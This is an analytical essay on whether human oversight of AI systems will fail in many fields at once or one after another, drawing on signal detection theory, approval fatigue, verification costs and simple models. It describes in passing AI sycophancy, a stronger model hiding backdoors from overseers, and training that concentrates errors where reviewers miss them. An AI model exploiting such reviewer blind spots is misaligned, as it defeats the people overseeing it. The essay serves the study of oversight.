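# Shared human cognitive limits and whether oversight of AI fails in many fields at once

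## What human oversight of AI depends on

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two parts monitoring and intervening, and defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and AI developers use human judgements both to train their systems and to catch mistakes. All of this works only while the people doing it can tell good output from bad. They may lose that ability as AI systems improve, and it is not known whether they would lose it in one field after another or in many fields at about the same time.

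### Where human judgement comes in

An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI output is correct or acceptable, for training or for use. Evaluators do more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human judgement as critical at every stage of alignment training (the part of training meant to make a system behave as people want), from choosing the data to overseeing the system in use.

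The most routine job in human oversight of AI is rating outputs. A developer shows an evaluator two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict what evaluators will prefer, then adjusts the main model to score well on those predictions. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, carries the evaluators' habits into the product. If they tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training pushes the system towards confident wrong answers. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, call the results of such training fragile and shallow, and cite sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, as an example.

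Auditors examine a whole model rather than a single answer, setting it tasks and reading the transcripts for dangerous abilities or behaviour that its developer did not intend. Some researchers would audit the developers too. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They propose that independent examiners question AI researchers, without AI help, about code and experiments that AI systems produced for them. If nobody responsible for the work understood it, the work would stop until somebody did.

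AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, running commands and changing files as they go. Anthropic set up its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the user's permission before such steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the prompts.

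### Oversight failure

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show that the checking has failed, since most of those commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which would do damage. One user refuses 27 of the damaging requests and, by mistake, three harmless ones. Another user refuses 30 requests at random and stops about one of the damaging ones. Both users approve 97% of the requests, but only the first user's approval is evidence that a request is harmless.

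Oversight of AI fails in a field when an evaluator's approval no longer reliably separates good AI work from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, splits a judge's performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the judge distinguishes flawed work from sound work, and it is zero when the judge rejects both at the same rate. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of a problem the judge needs before rejecting work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, explains that a single accuracy score is not enough because accuracy can change either when the judge sees the difference better or when the judge becomes more suspicious. Oversight failure is a collapse of sensitivity, so an evaluator who becomes stricter and rejects half of all work, good and bad alike, has not fixed it.

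How reliably people must judge AI outputs depends on the field. A false acceptance is the approval of a wrong output, and a rate of false acceptance that is tolerable in film summaries would be unacceptable in prescriptions. The consequences are worse when approvals are used for training, because a system that learns from approvals unconnected to correctness learns to win approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for tasks that are hard to supervise and lack a clear test of success, where human approval "does not indicate correctness".

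### Checking work and doing it

Human oversight of AI can fail long before or long after the AI becomes better at a task than its evaluator.

People can often check work that they could not produce. Checking a finished Sudoku grid takes 27 quick inspections (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes), however long the grid took to fill in. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), this is because generating a solution means searching a vast space of possibilities, while verifying one means testing a single candidate. Anyone who can verify solutions could in principle generate one by testing candidates until one passes, so the only difference is the effort of the search. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is an open question in computer science, known as P versus NP. The advantage of checking varies a lot between tasks, and *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with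 Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that for some tasks checking takes almost as much effort as solving. For example, people usually check a long sum by adding it up again.

Experiments in which AI systems supervise other AI systems give a rough sense of the size of this variation. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and measured ability on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. With the same 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time when the stronger model was hiding a backdoor in code and 9% in a war game. These are estimates from a theoretical model fitted to the games, and no human evaluator took part.

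The opposite case, in which people accept errors they would have avoided on their own, appeared in an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave 758 of the firm's consultants realistic work, some with access to the AI model GPT-4 and some without. One task, a business problem with figures and interview notes, was chosen to be beyond what GPT-4 could do well. In the published version of the paper, 84% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, against 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. The two AI groups were faster, at roughly 31 and 26 minutes against 38, and graders found their answers more coherent. The experiment measures oversight only indirectly, because the consultants were solving the problem with AI rather than signing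 off a finished answer, and GPT-4 in 2023 was far weaker than today's systems. Still, the AI's errors got past specialists working in their own field, even though it was no better than they were at the task.

### Shared limits and specialised knowledge

What an evaluator brings to oversight falls roughly into two parts, shared limits and specialised knowledge. The shared limits are much the same in every field. Evaluators have limited time, attention and working memory, and they tend to find fluent arguments convincing. Specialised knowledge is what an evaluator knows about one field and cannot carry over to another.

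Oversight of AI depends on the reviewer having both the knowledge to spot errors and the time to use it, and either can be missing without the other. For example, a toxicologist might receive a 50-page safety report from an AI system at four in the afternoon, with a decision due at five. She reads the summary, finds it clear and sensible, and signs. A table on page 37 gives a dose in milligrams that should be in micrograms. She knows enough to spot the error immediately, but she runs out of time before reaching that page.

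Attention does not help a reviewer who doesn't know which steps are likely to contain errors. A historian with a free week might read a two-page proof line by line, look up every symbol, and find each step plausible. Halfway down, the proof passes from "every function in this family has an upper bound" to "one upper bound serves for the whole family". The second claim does not follow from the first. A mathematician would notice this at once, but the historian could take another month and still approve the proof.

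The effects of field-specific knowledge and shared cognitive limits on oversight can't be fully separated. Knowledge saves time, since a specialist knows where to look first. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that the overseer is typically either a domain expert or an oversight expert, who is trained in how AI systems fail. Some of that training presumably carries over between fields. Expertise also doesn't protect against every shared limit. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the way an AI tool presents its help can change how much evidence people demand before they decide, and that domain experts were also affected.

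Other researchers similarly distinguish between how much people have to evaluate and how hard it is to evaluate. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the difficulty of supervising AI to the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks, including limited attention and throughput, and verification limited by expertise.

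Research on scalable oversight, which tries to keep human judgement useful as AI systems grow more capable, is divided in the same way. Amodei and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2016, asked how to train a system well when human oversight is scarce. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) redefined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most proposals are forms of assisted review, in which an AI system helps the evaluator. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including debate, where AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and self-critique, where a model points out flaws in its own output.

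Bowman and colleagues suggested a way to test such methods before AI systems surpass everyone. Researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists get wrong, then give the non-specialists AI help and compare their results with the specialists'. This design reproduces the historian's problem much better than the toxicologist's. Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no work on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, and of no documented case in which a leading AI developer uses scalable oversight protocols in production.

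### Jaggedness and the two predictions

AI ability is uneven. In the consultants' experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks well inside what AI can do and others, which look about as hard to a person, outside it. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) treat jaggedness as unevenness across tasks compared with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A model whose peaks and dips match the human ones therefore counts as smooth, even if it is much better or much worse than people overall. They also propose an index that summarizes jaggedness as one number. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the average of strong human contestants in competition mathematics and one standard deviation below the human average on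 visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was above the average on both, so a weakness relative to people can disappear within one generation of models.

Oversight of AI could fail in many fields at once even if the AI's ability varies between them. If oversight depended only on how the AI's skill compares with the evaluator's knowledge, uneven ability should make it fail at different times in different fields. But the length, speed and polish of AI output also strain cognitive limits that evaluators in every field share. A model that is strong at chemistry but weak at contract law can still produce dozens of forty-page contracts in prose as smooth as its writing on chemistry. If anything, its weakness makes oversight harder, because there are more errors for a tired reader to miss.

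Oversight should fail in many fields within a short period, in a broad wave, if shared cognitive limits are the first cause of failure, because lawyers, chemists and programmers have much the same limits and increasingly use the same few models. If oversight depends mainly on specialised knowledge, it should fail field by field over time, in a staggered pattern, with evaluators holding out longest where they know most and where AI lags furthest behind. Mixtures are possible, such as a cluster of fields failing together while a few hold out for years.

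Whether fields fail within a short time of one another should be judged against how long institutions take to react, and they need warning before they can react. Under staggered failure, the first field to fail can alert the others. If courts discover that lawyers have been approving worthless AI research, hospitals have time to look at their own procedures. In a broad wave, the other fields are already failing when the warning arrives. Even staggered failure doesn't guarantee early warning, because false acceptances are by definition errors that the evaluator did not notice. Somebody has to find them another way, such as through a program that crashes or a patient who gets worse. Where outcomes are slow or vague, oversight could fail years before anyone knows. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, which looks like diligence from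 outside because every form is signed.

Institutions also need to be able to move effort to where oversight is failing. If fields fail at different times, some will have capacity to spare, but that capacity may not be useful elsewhere. If fields fail because their evaluators do not know enough, the spare people are specialists in something else, and a chemist is little help in checking proofs. Money, tools and lessons about procedure can move between fields, but knowledge mostly cannot, and new specialists take years to train. Hours of careful reading are much easier to move or buy, but if every field lacks them at once, no field has any to spare.

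## The arguments for a broad wave and for staggered failure

Few researchers have asked directly whether oversight of AI will fail in many fields at once or in one field after another. Most have studied one part of the question, such as how people behave when they approve hundreds of requests, or what resources checking requires in different kinds of work. The argument for each prediction therefore has to combine the work of several authors, most of whom were writing about something else.

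### The case for a broad wave

The argument for a broad wave has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators in every field draw on the same capacities: time, attention, working memory and resistance to fluent argument.
2. AI output strains those capacities through its volume, its length and its fluency.
3. Volume, length and fluency grow together across fields.
4. So the strain passes the limit of what evaluators can handle in nearly every field at about the same time.

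Voudouris and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, provide support for the idea that evaluators share the same weaknesses. Of the five bottlenecks they list in human supervision, four apply to judging legal briefs as much as to judging chemistry: biased judgement that shifts with context, disputed values, limited attention and throughput, and a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise. Only the fifth, verification limited by expertise, depends on the field. Their workshop proposal gives examples of the biases. An irrelevant third option can change which of the other two people prefer, a number seen earlier can pull later estimates towards it, and people often stop searching once they find something acceptable. They argue that these distortions contaminate the feedback that companies use to train AI products.

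*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) offers a mathematical version of the argument. It models the evaluator as a communication channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. Forming a judgement and expressing it in words or a rating both use capacity. The main result is that the error of a system that learns from such judgements has a lower and an upper bound, both of which depend on the channel's capacity. Collecting more ratings through the same channel may therefore help little. Once the useful signal has filled the channel, further training fits the system to the evaluators' quirks, which would explain sycophancy. But the proof assumes that capacity is limited, and the paper leaves measuring the capacity of real evaluators to future work.

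AI agents strain evaluators' capacities more than chatbots do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person who approves an agent's steps has to pursue her own goal, grant permissions, judge whether each step is correct and try to foresee side effects, all at the same time. She would also have to read the agent's reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools and the messages between its components, which arrive faster than she can read them and fill her working memory. Suppose the agent asks to delete a folder. Deleting it is harmless if the agent copied the contents somewhere else eleven steps ago, but the files are lost if the copy failed. The screen doesn't show whether the copy succeeded, so she has to remember or go back and look.

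The volume of AI output grows with the number of agents as well as their speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure gets through. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a related criticism of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). External reviewers objected to treating AI systems like human employees, partly because AI output may exceed what people can realistically review and partly because AI systems are more likely to go wrong in the same way at once.

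The volume of AI output can be a problem even in mathematics, where checking is unusually rigorous. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how OpenAI released a long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, and then more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts a month later, while mathematicians were still digesting the first. Some of the later manuscripts were at an early stage of verification, and OpenAI has since revised or withdrawn a few. Software can confirm that a formal proof follows from the statement it starts with, but people still have to decide whether that statement is a faithful version of the original problem.

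More reliable AI systems can also be harder to audit. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that an auditor may see a stream of output that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. If AI systems make fewer mistakes in every field, auditors in every field will have this problem more often.

The errors that remain also become harder to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose, for example, that a system makes 100 errors, half of them arithmetic slips and half unjustified assumptions, and a reviewer catches 90% of the slips but only 20% of the assumptions, or 55 errors in total. If training then removes exactly the errors she caught, five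 slips and 40 assumptions remain in the next batch of work. Fewer errors now get past her in total, but with the same skill she catches only 12 or 13 of the 45, or about 28% instead of 55%.

Bowkis and colleagues also note that human reviewers share systematic biases. They are writing about AI safety research, where these biases help explain why ten favourable studies may amount to much less than ten independent pieces of evidence. Extending their point to a broad wave of oversight failures is an inference. If reviewers in medicine and law share those biases too, training will push errors in both fields into the same blind spots.

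Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop. A tired overseer accepts a rationale because it reads well, the developer counts her approval as a success, and the next version of the system produces summaries that are even easier to skim. They expect the damage to accumulate "across every domain agents are deployed into". They come closest of the writers discussed here to predicting a broad wave, but they do not claim that the damage will reach every domain at once.

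### Do volume, length and fluency grow together?

The weakest premise in the argument is that volume, length and fluency grow together across fields. Most of the available evidence is instead about the ability of AI systems, which does tend to rise on many tests together. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found the same pattern in models released from 2019 to 2025, with positive correlations for all 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks it compared.

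These figures probably exaggerate how closely abilities move together. Epoch AI itself cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations when data are sparse. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single "general capability" component accounts for about half the variance in scores, leaving the rest unexplained.

A bigger problem is that abilities in two fields can rise at the same rate, with models ranked in the same order in both, and still reach a given level years apart. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a human professional, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in different domains but different absolute levels, and METR expects horizons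 across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI's horizon in one field is 100 times as long as in another. If both double every seven months, the long-run rate in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the second field reaches the first one's present level in nearly four years. If both double every four months, the faster pace that METR thought possible for 2024, it takes a little over two years.

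But a model's ability doesn't tire evaluators, so its unequal ability across subjects doesn't settle the matter. Fluency and length depend mostly on the model, which writes just as smoothly and at the same length about subjects it is weak in, so the premise looks sound for those two qualities.

However, an answer's length is a poor guide to the effort needed to evaluate it. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. Evaluating forty pages on chemistry could therefore take far more or less work than evaluating forty on contract law.

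Volume fits the premise worst, because it depends on how many people in a field hand their work to AI and how long they let it run, and fields differ in both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) observes that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in areas where people can check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. However, 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. Human checking was thus the main safeguard across a wide range of work, most of which had not yet faced the full volume of output from long-running agents.

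If companies in many industries give AI agents more autonomy in the same year or two, perhaps because a new generation of agents makes it worthwhile, the volume of work to oversee could rise almost everywhere at once. That won't happen if hospitals wait five years longer than software firms. The argument for a broad wave therefore depends at least as much on the pace of adoption as on human psychology.

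### Buying more attention

The argument also treats the limit on what evaluators can handle as fixed, but two lines of thought among AI safety researchers suggest that it can change.

Researchers who study training on human feedback have divided its problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would need a different method. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. For example, evaluators paid per answer have a reason to rush, but a developer can change how it pays them. The problems they class as fundamental include that people judge difficult work poorly, even with full information and plenty of time, and that a system can easily mislead people into approving its output.

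That sorting splits the shared limits, with time and attention on the fixable side and susceptibility to persuasive output on the other. It dates from 2023, when evaluators mostly compared short chatbot answers, and the line between the two classes was always soft. Still, it gives a reason to expect that ordinary management can fix the attention problem. The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues collect are mostly of that kind: compulsory breaks, rotating people between tasks, asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's, planting known errors to find out which reviewers are still paying attention, and keeping the job of checking away from anyone who profits from approval. None of these requires knowledge of a particular field. However, people may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying on AI too much.

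A related view treats oversight as a question of how much time to give each judgement. With enough hours, a competent person could usually tell whether an AI action was good. But there are too many actions to review them all that thoroughly, so whoever runs the project has to decide how much time each one gets, and that determines how subtle a problem the reviewers will find.

Suppose a company has ten reviewers who can each spend 20 hours a week checking code, and its agents submit 400 changes a week. An even split gives 30 minutes per change. If a well-hidden security flaw takes three hours to find, the reviewers will miss it, even though any of them could find it with enough time. But the company could spend three hours on each of the 30 changes that touch passwords or payments, where flaws do the most harm, and 15 minutes on each of the other 370. That would take 182.5 of the 200 available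 hours and give reviewers a good chance of finding the flaw if it is in one of those 30 changes. The company could also hire more reviewers, but that would do less to shorten the wait for each review, and an agent that must wait three hours for permission may be of little use.

On this view, oversight gets more expensive and fails when an adequate check costs more than anyone will pay, so it has no single breaking point. AI assistance may lower that cost, though *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the evidence so far as mixed. Some actions will also be too subtle to check on any budget, and for those it makes no difference whether people cannot afford the check or could never have done it.

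The spending view is persuasive about what people *could* do, but whether they will do it is less certain. One reason is that it is hard to know in advance how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points when they worked alone. To bring both up to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. A manager who went by the accuracy scores alone would have set aside the same number of hours for each.

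People also decide for themselves how much to check, and they tend to check less over time. In the interviews behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described looking closely at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another felt that anyone who did without AI would fall behind, because others were using it. Checking less after good results is a sensible use of limited attention as long as past performance is a good guide to the next task. But a run of good work can also lead people to check less just before the AI meets a task it can't do.

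Company incentives could also produce a broad wave. Catalini and colleagues argue that as checking becomes the scarce resource, it becomes rational for each firm to deploy unverified AI work, because the firm keeps the gains while everyone else shares the risk. This kind of competition isn't limited to one industry. If it determines how much firms spend on checking, many fields could underspend in the same years and fail together, even though each could in principle do better.

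### The case for staggered failure

The argument for staggered failure starts from differences between fields:

1. Evaluators' specialised knowledge differs from field to field, and it determines what they catch.
2. The cost of verifying AI work differs from field to field.
3. AI systems gain their abilities in some order, with gaps in between.
4. So oversight fails in one field after another, and latest where evaluators know most, where checking is cheapest and where AI lags furthest behind.

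Celik and Al-Hashimi write that a novice may need days to assess a claim that an expert can assess in minutes. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts rely on AI too much when they step slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in a language she doesn't know. UK AISI expects a similar problem in audits of AI research, where auditors may often be unfamiliar with the code.

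The economic model of Catalini and colleagues gives the fullest account of differences in the cost of verification. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify the result falls much more slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. The model sorts work into four zones by comparing these two costs.

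| | People can afford to verify | People cannot afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Oversight failure corresponds roughly to the runaway risk zone, where AI can do the work for almost nothing but nobody can afford to check it. A field whose work people can't afford to check enters that zone when automating it becomes cheap enough, and there is no reason for that to happen in every field in the same year.

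Fields also differ in how well they correct their mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physics, where researchers can test most hypotheses, has been good at correcting its errors over time, while psychology, where firm tests are harder to find, has been less good at it. Even in physics, correction could be slow. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and the field abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

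Similar differences exist within single fields. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof than about conceptual work, where neither is available. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is consistent with this. Automated researchers made progress on ten known kinds of misbehaviour, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, but the paper cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Oversight of conceptual AI safety research could therefore fail years before oversight of the experimental and formal work. Fields may be too broad a unit for predicting when oversight will fail, and the dates would vary more across tasks than across professions.

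In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, the Georgetown University policy researcher Toner suggests four reasons why AI may stay uneven. Some tasks are easy to verify, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Some tasks have context that is easy to give a model. A codebase is just text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to deal with several clumsy web portals, out-of-date instructions and the people who know how to get an exception approved. In some settings, adversaries try to make the AI fail, and some work is physical. Toner asks people to focus more on the order in which abilities appear and the time between them, and less on where the trend ends up.

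She was talking about what AI can do, and the link to evaluators is an inference. She also called her conclusions tentative and left open the possibility that AI will eventually surpass people at most or all things. Gaps can close quickly, as the jump from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro on visual puzzles showed. For the argument to work, the gaps only have to last longer than institutions take to react.

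Toner's reasons and the economists' costs partly offset each other. AI tends to improve fastest where checking is easy, because easy checking is what makes the training work. In mathematics and programming, AI has improved quickly, but evaluators have proof checkers and tests to help them. In business strategy, AI has had much less to learn from, but evaluators may wait years to find out whether the advice was good. Oversight therefore lasts longer in fields like mathematics than AI's strength would suggest, and fails sooner in fields like business strategy than AI's weakness would suggest, which brings the dates of failure closer together. Oversight could even fail first in fields where AI is still mediocre but evaluators can't tell.

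### Do evaluators use what they know?

The weakest step in the argument for staggered failure is the assumption that specialised knowledge determines what evaluators catch. There are signs that people overseeing agents often don't use what they know. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, which raise no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the particular fault. Mitchell and colleagues report similar habits among experienced developers, who trusted that an agent would do what its plan said and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

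If senior developers check code the way beginners do, their greater expertise stops mattering, and the fields where evaluators know most lose their advantage, as the argument for a broad wave implies. But the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from software, and the 36-person study does not show how much better its participants would have done with more time. Experts may also take in more at a glance than novices, which would make the limits less strict for them.

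People can also lose the knowledge that oversight requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the skills needed to do it. Gaube and colleagues see the same dilemma and call for deliberate investment in maintaining overseers' expertise. Catalini and colleagues add two economic mechanisms. Companies automate the routine work from which juniors used to learn, so fewer people become experts, and existing experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them.

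If this happens in every field that uses AI heavily, the differences in knowledge that make fields fail at different times will shrink as the most expert people lose expertise. But the evidence for lasting loss is still weak. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and early results from brain recordings of people writing essays with AI. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but they caution that this does not establish a lasting loss of skill. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Even if they are right, expertise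 erodes over careers, so its loss is a poor explanation for failures within a year or two of each other.

The last difficulty is that fields with different verification costs can still depend on the same people. The model of Catalini and colleagues has a single, finite budget of human time for the whole economy, and fields that need the same people draw on the same part of it. A security specialist who spends the week on a bank's new software is not available to a hospital, so a surge in AI work in one field can weaken checking in another where costs have not changed.

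Fields can differ in how long checking takes and still share a shortage of time. The gap between their failures then depends on how fast the amount of AI work grows. Suppose two fields have equal hours for checking and equal amounts of AI work, but checking takes four times as long in one as in the other. If the amount of AI work doubles every year, the field with faster checking keeps up for two years longer. If it doubles every three months, the difference is six months.

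## A model of when oversight fails in each field

Whether shared cognitive limits make oversight fail in many fields at once depends on how they combine with specialised knowledge. Gaube and colleagues, who treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, list both kinds of obstacle: too little time to look at the evidence, lapses of attention and motivation, and gaps in training. They leave open whether plenty of one resource, such as time, makes up for a lack of another, such as training. The three small models below are illustrations that each assume a different answer, and their numbers are invented unless a source is named. The models can't predict when oversight will fail, but they show which facts about people and AI systems matter.

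### If knowledge and general ability add up

Suppose that an evaluator's skill at checking is g + k. The general part, g, is the same in every field and covers attention, time, memory and resistance to fluent argument. The other part, k, is knowledge of one field. An AI system's ability to get bad work approved starts at b, which differs between fields, and rises by r points a month. Oversight fails when the AI system catches up with the evaluator:

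months until failure = (g + k − b) ÷ r

| | k | b | Months until failure if g = 20, r = 1 | If g falls to 10 | If r rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 10 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Field B | 16 | 4 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Field C | 25 | 1 | 44 | 34 | 22 |

Halving everyone's general ability, g, brings each failure forward by ten months, but fields A and C still fail 20 months apart because g shifts every date equally. If this is how checking works, evidence that all people tire and skim helps us estimate how soon oversight will fail, but not whether fields will fail together. Faster AI progress does bring the dates closer together. Doubling r halves the gap between A and C to ten months.

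The result depends on AI improving at the same rate in every field. If r were 0.5 in field C and 1 in field A, oversight in field C would last 88 months. Halving g would shorten that by 20 months, but would shorten oversight in field A by only ten, so the gap between them would shrink from 64 months to 54. A shared weakness can therefore bring the failure dates slightly closer together, because it shortens oversight most where AI improves slowly.

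The spread of dates in this model comes from the spread in k − b, which is how far specialists are ahead of AI in each field. The nearest published measure of that spread is the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues. For each task, they calculate a z-score by subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. They cap z-scores at 3 in either direction so that one extremely superhuman result doesn't dominate the index. The index, J, is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across tasks.

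Their Gemini example shows how J is calculated. On the 2025 AIME, a 15-question American mathematics contest, the human average was 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. The mean of the two z-scores is 0.49, and each is about 1.5 away from it, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J is lower, at 0.91.

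In the additive model, the standard deviation of the failure dates would be J ÷ r if J compared AI with specialists and if AI that was better at a task was also better at getting bad work in it approved. Gemini's average z-score rose by 0.89 between the two versions. If r is 0.89, the standard deviation would be about 1.7 model generations when J is 1.50 and about one generation when J is 0.91. Two tasks are far too few for an estimate, and Morris and colleagues present the example only to illustrate the method. The same numbers also give reason to doubt that r is the same for every task, since in one generation the model gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics, where it was already close to full marks.

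A single index also hides unevenness within a field. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the observation that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one. These failures may matter more to an evaluator than the model's average accuracy, because she can't tell from a question whether the model will get it wrong.

### If either limit is enough to cause failure

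The toxicologist who never reached page 37 had enough knowledge but too little time, while the historian with the flawed proof had enough time but too little knowledge. Neither could use what they had to make up for what they lacked. This suggests a model in which oversight of a field fails at the earlier of two dates. The first is T, the month when AI work starts to need more hours of careful attention than people can give it. For now, T is the same in every field. The second is the month when AI errors become too subtle for the field's specialists to find, however long they look. Suppose there are six fields, which reach this second date after 6, 14, 22, 34, 46 and 60 months.

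| Knowledge runs out (month) | Failure if T = 12 | Failure if T = 24 | Failure if T = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 22 | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| 34 | 12 | 24 | 34 |
| 46 | 12 | 24 | 46 |
| 60 | 12 | 24 | 60 |

When T is 72 months, attention never runs short before knowledge does, and the failures are spread over four and a half years. When T is 24, three fields fail one by one, and then the three best-informed fields fail together. When T is 12, five of the six fail in the same month. Specialists who know more still hold out longer, but only until T. Extra knowledge doesn't delay failure past that point, so training the sixth field's specialists until they could last 90 months would not change when oversight there fails.

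The early failures might not be much of a warning either. With T at 24, the first field fails 18 months before the cluster, but it fails because its specialists don't know enough. The natural response is to train specialists, which might not help the other fields because they are about to run out of hours.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be separate. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Their subject is techniques for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to fields of work. If each of six fields has a 10% chance of losing effective oversight in a given year, an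 average of 0.6 fields fail per year whether or not the failures are linked. But the chance that all six fail in the same year is one in a million if the failures are independent and 10% if they share a single cause.

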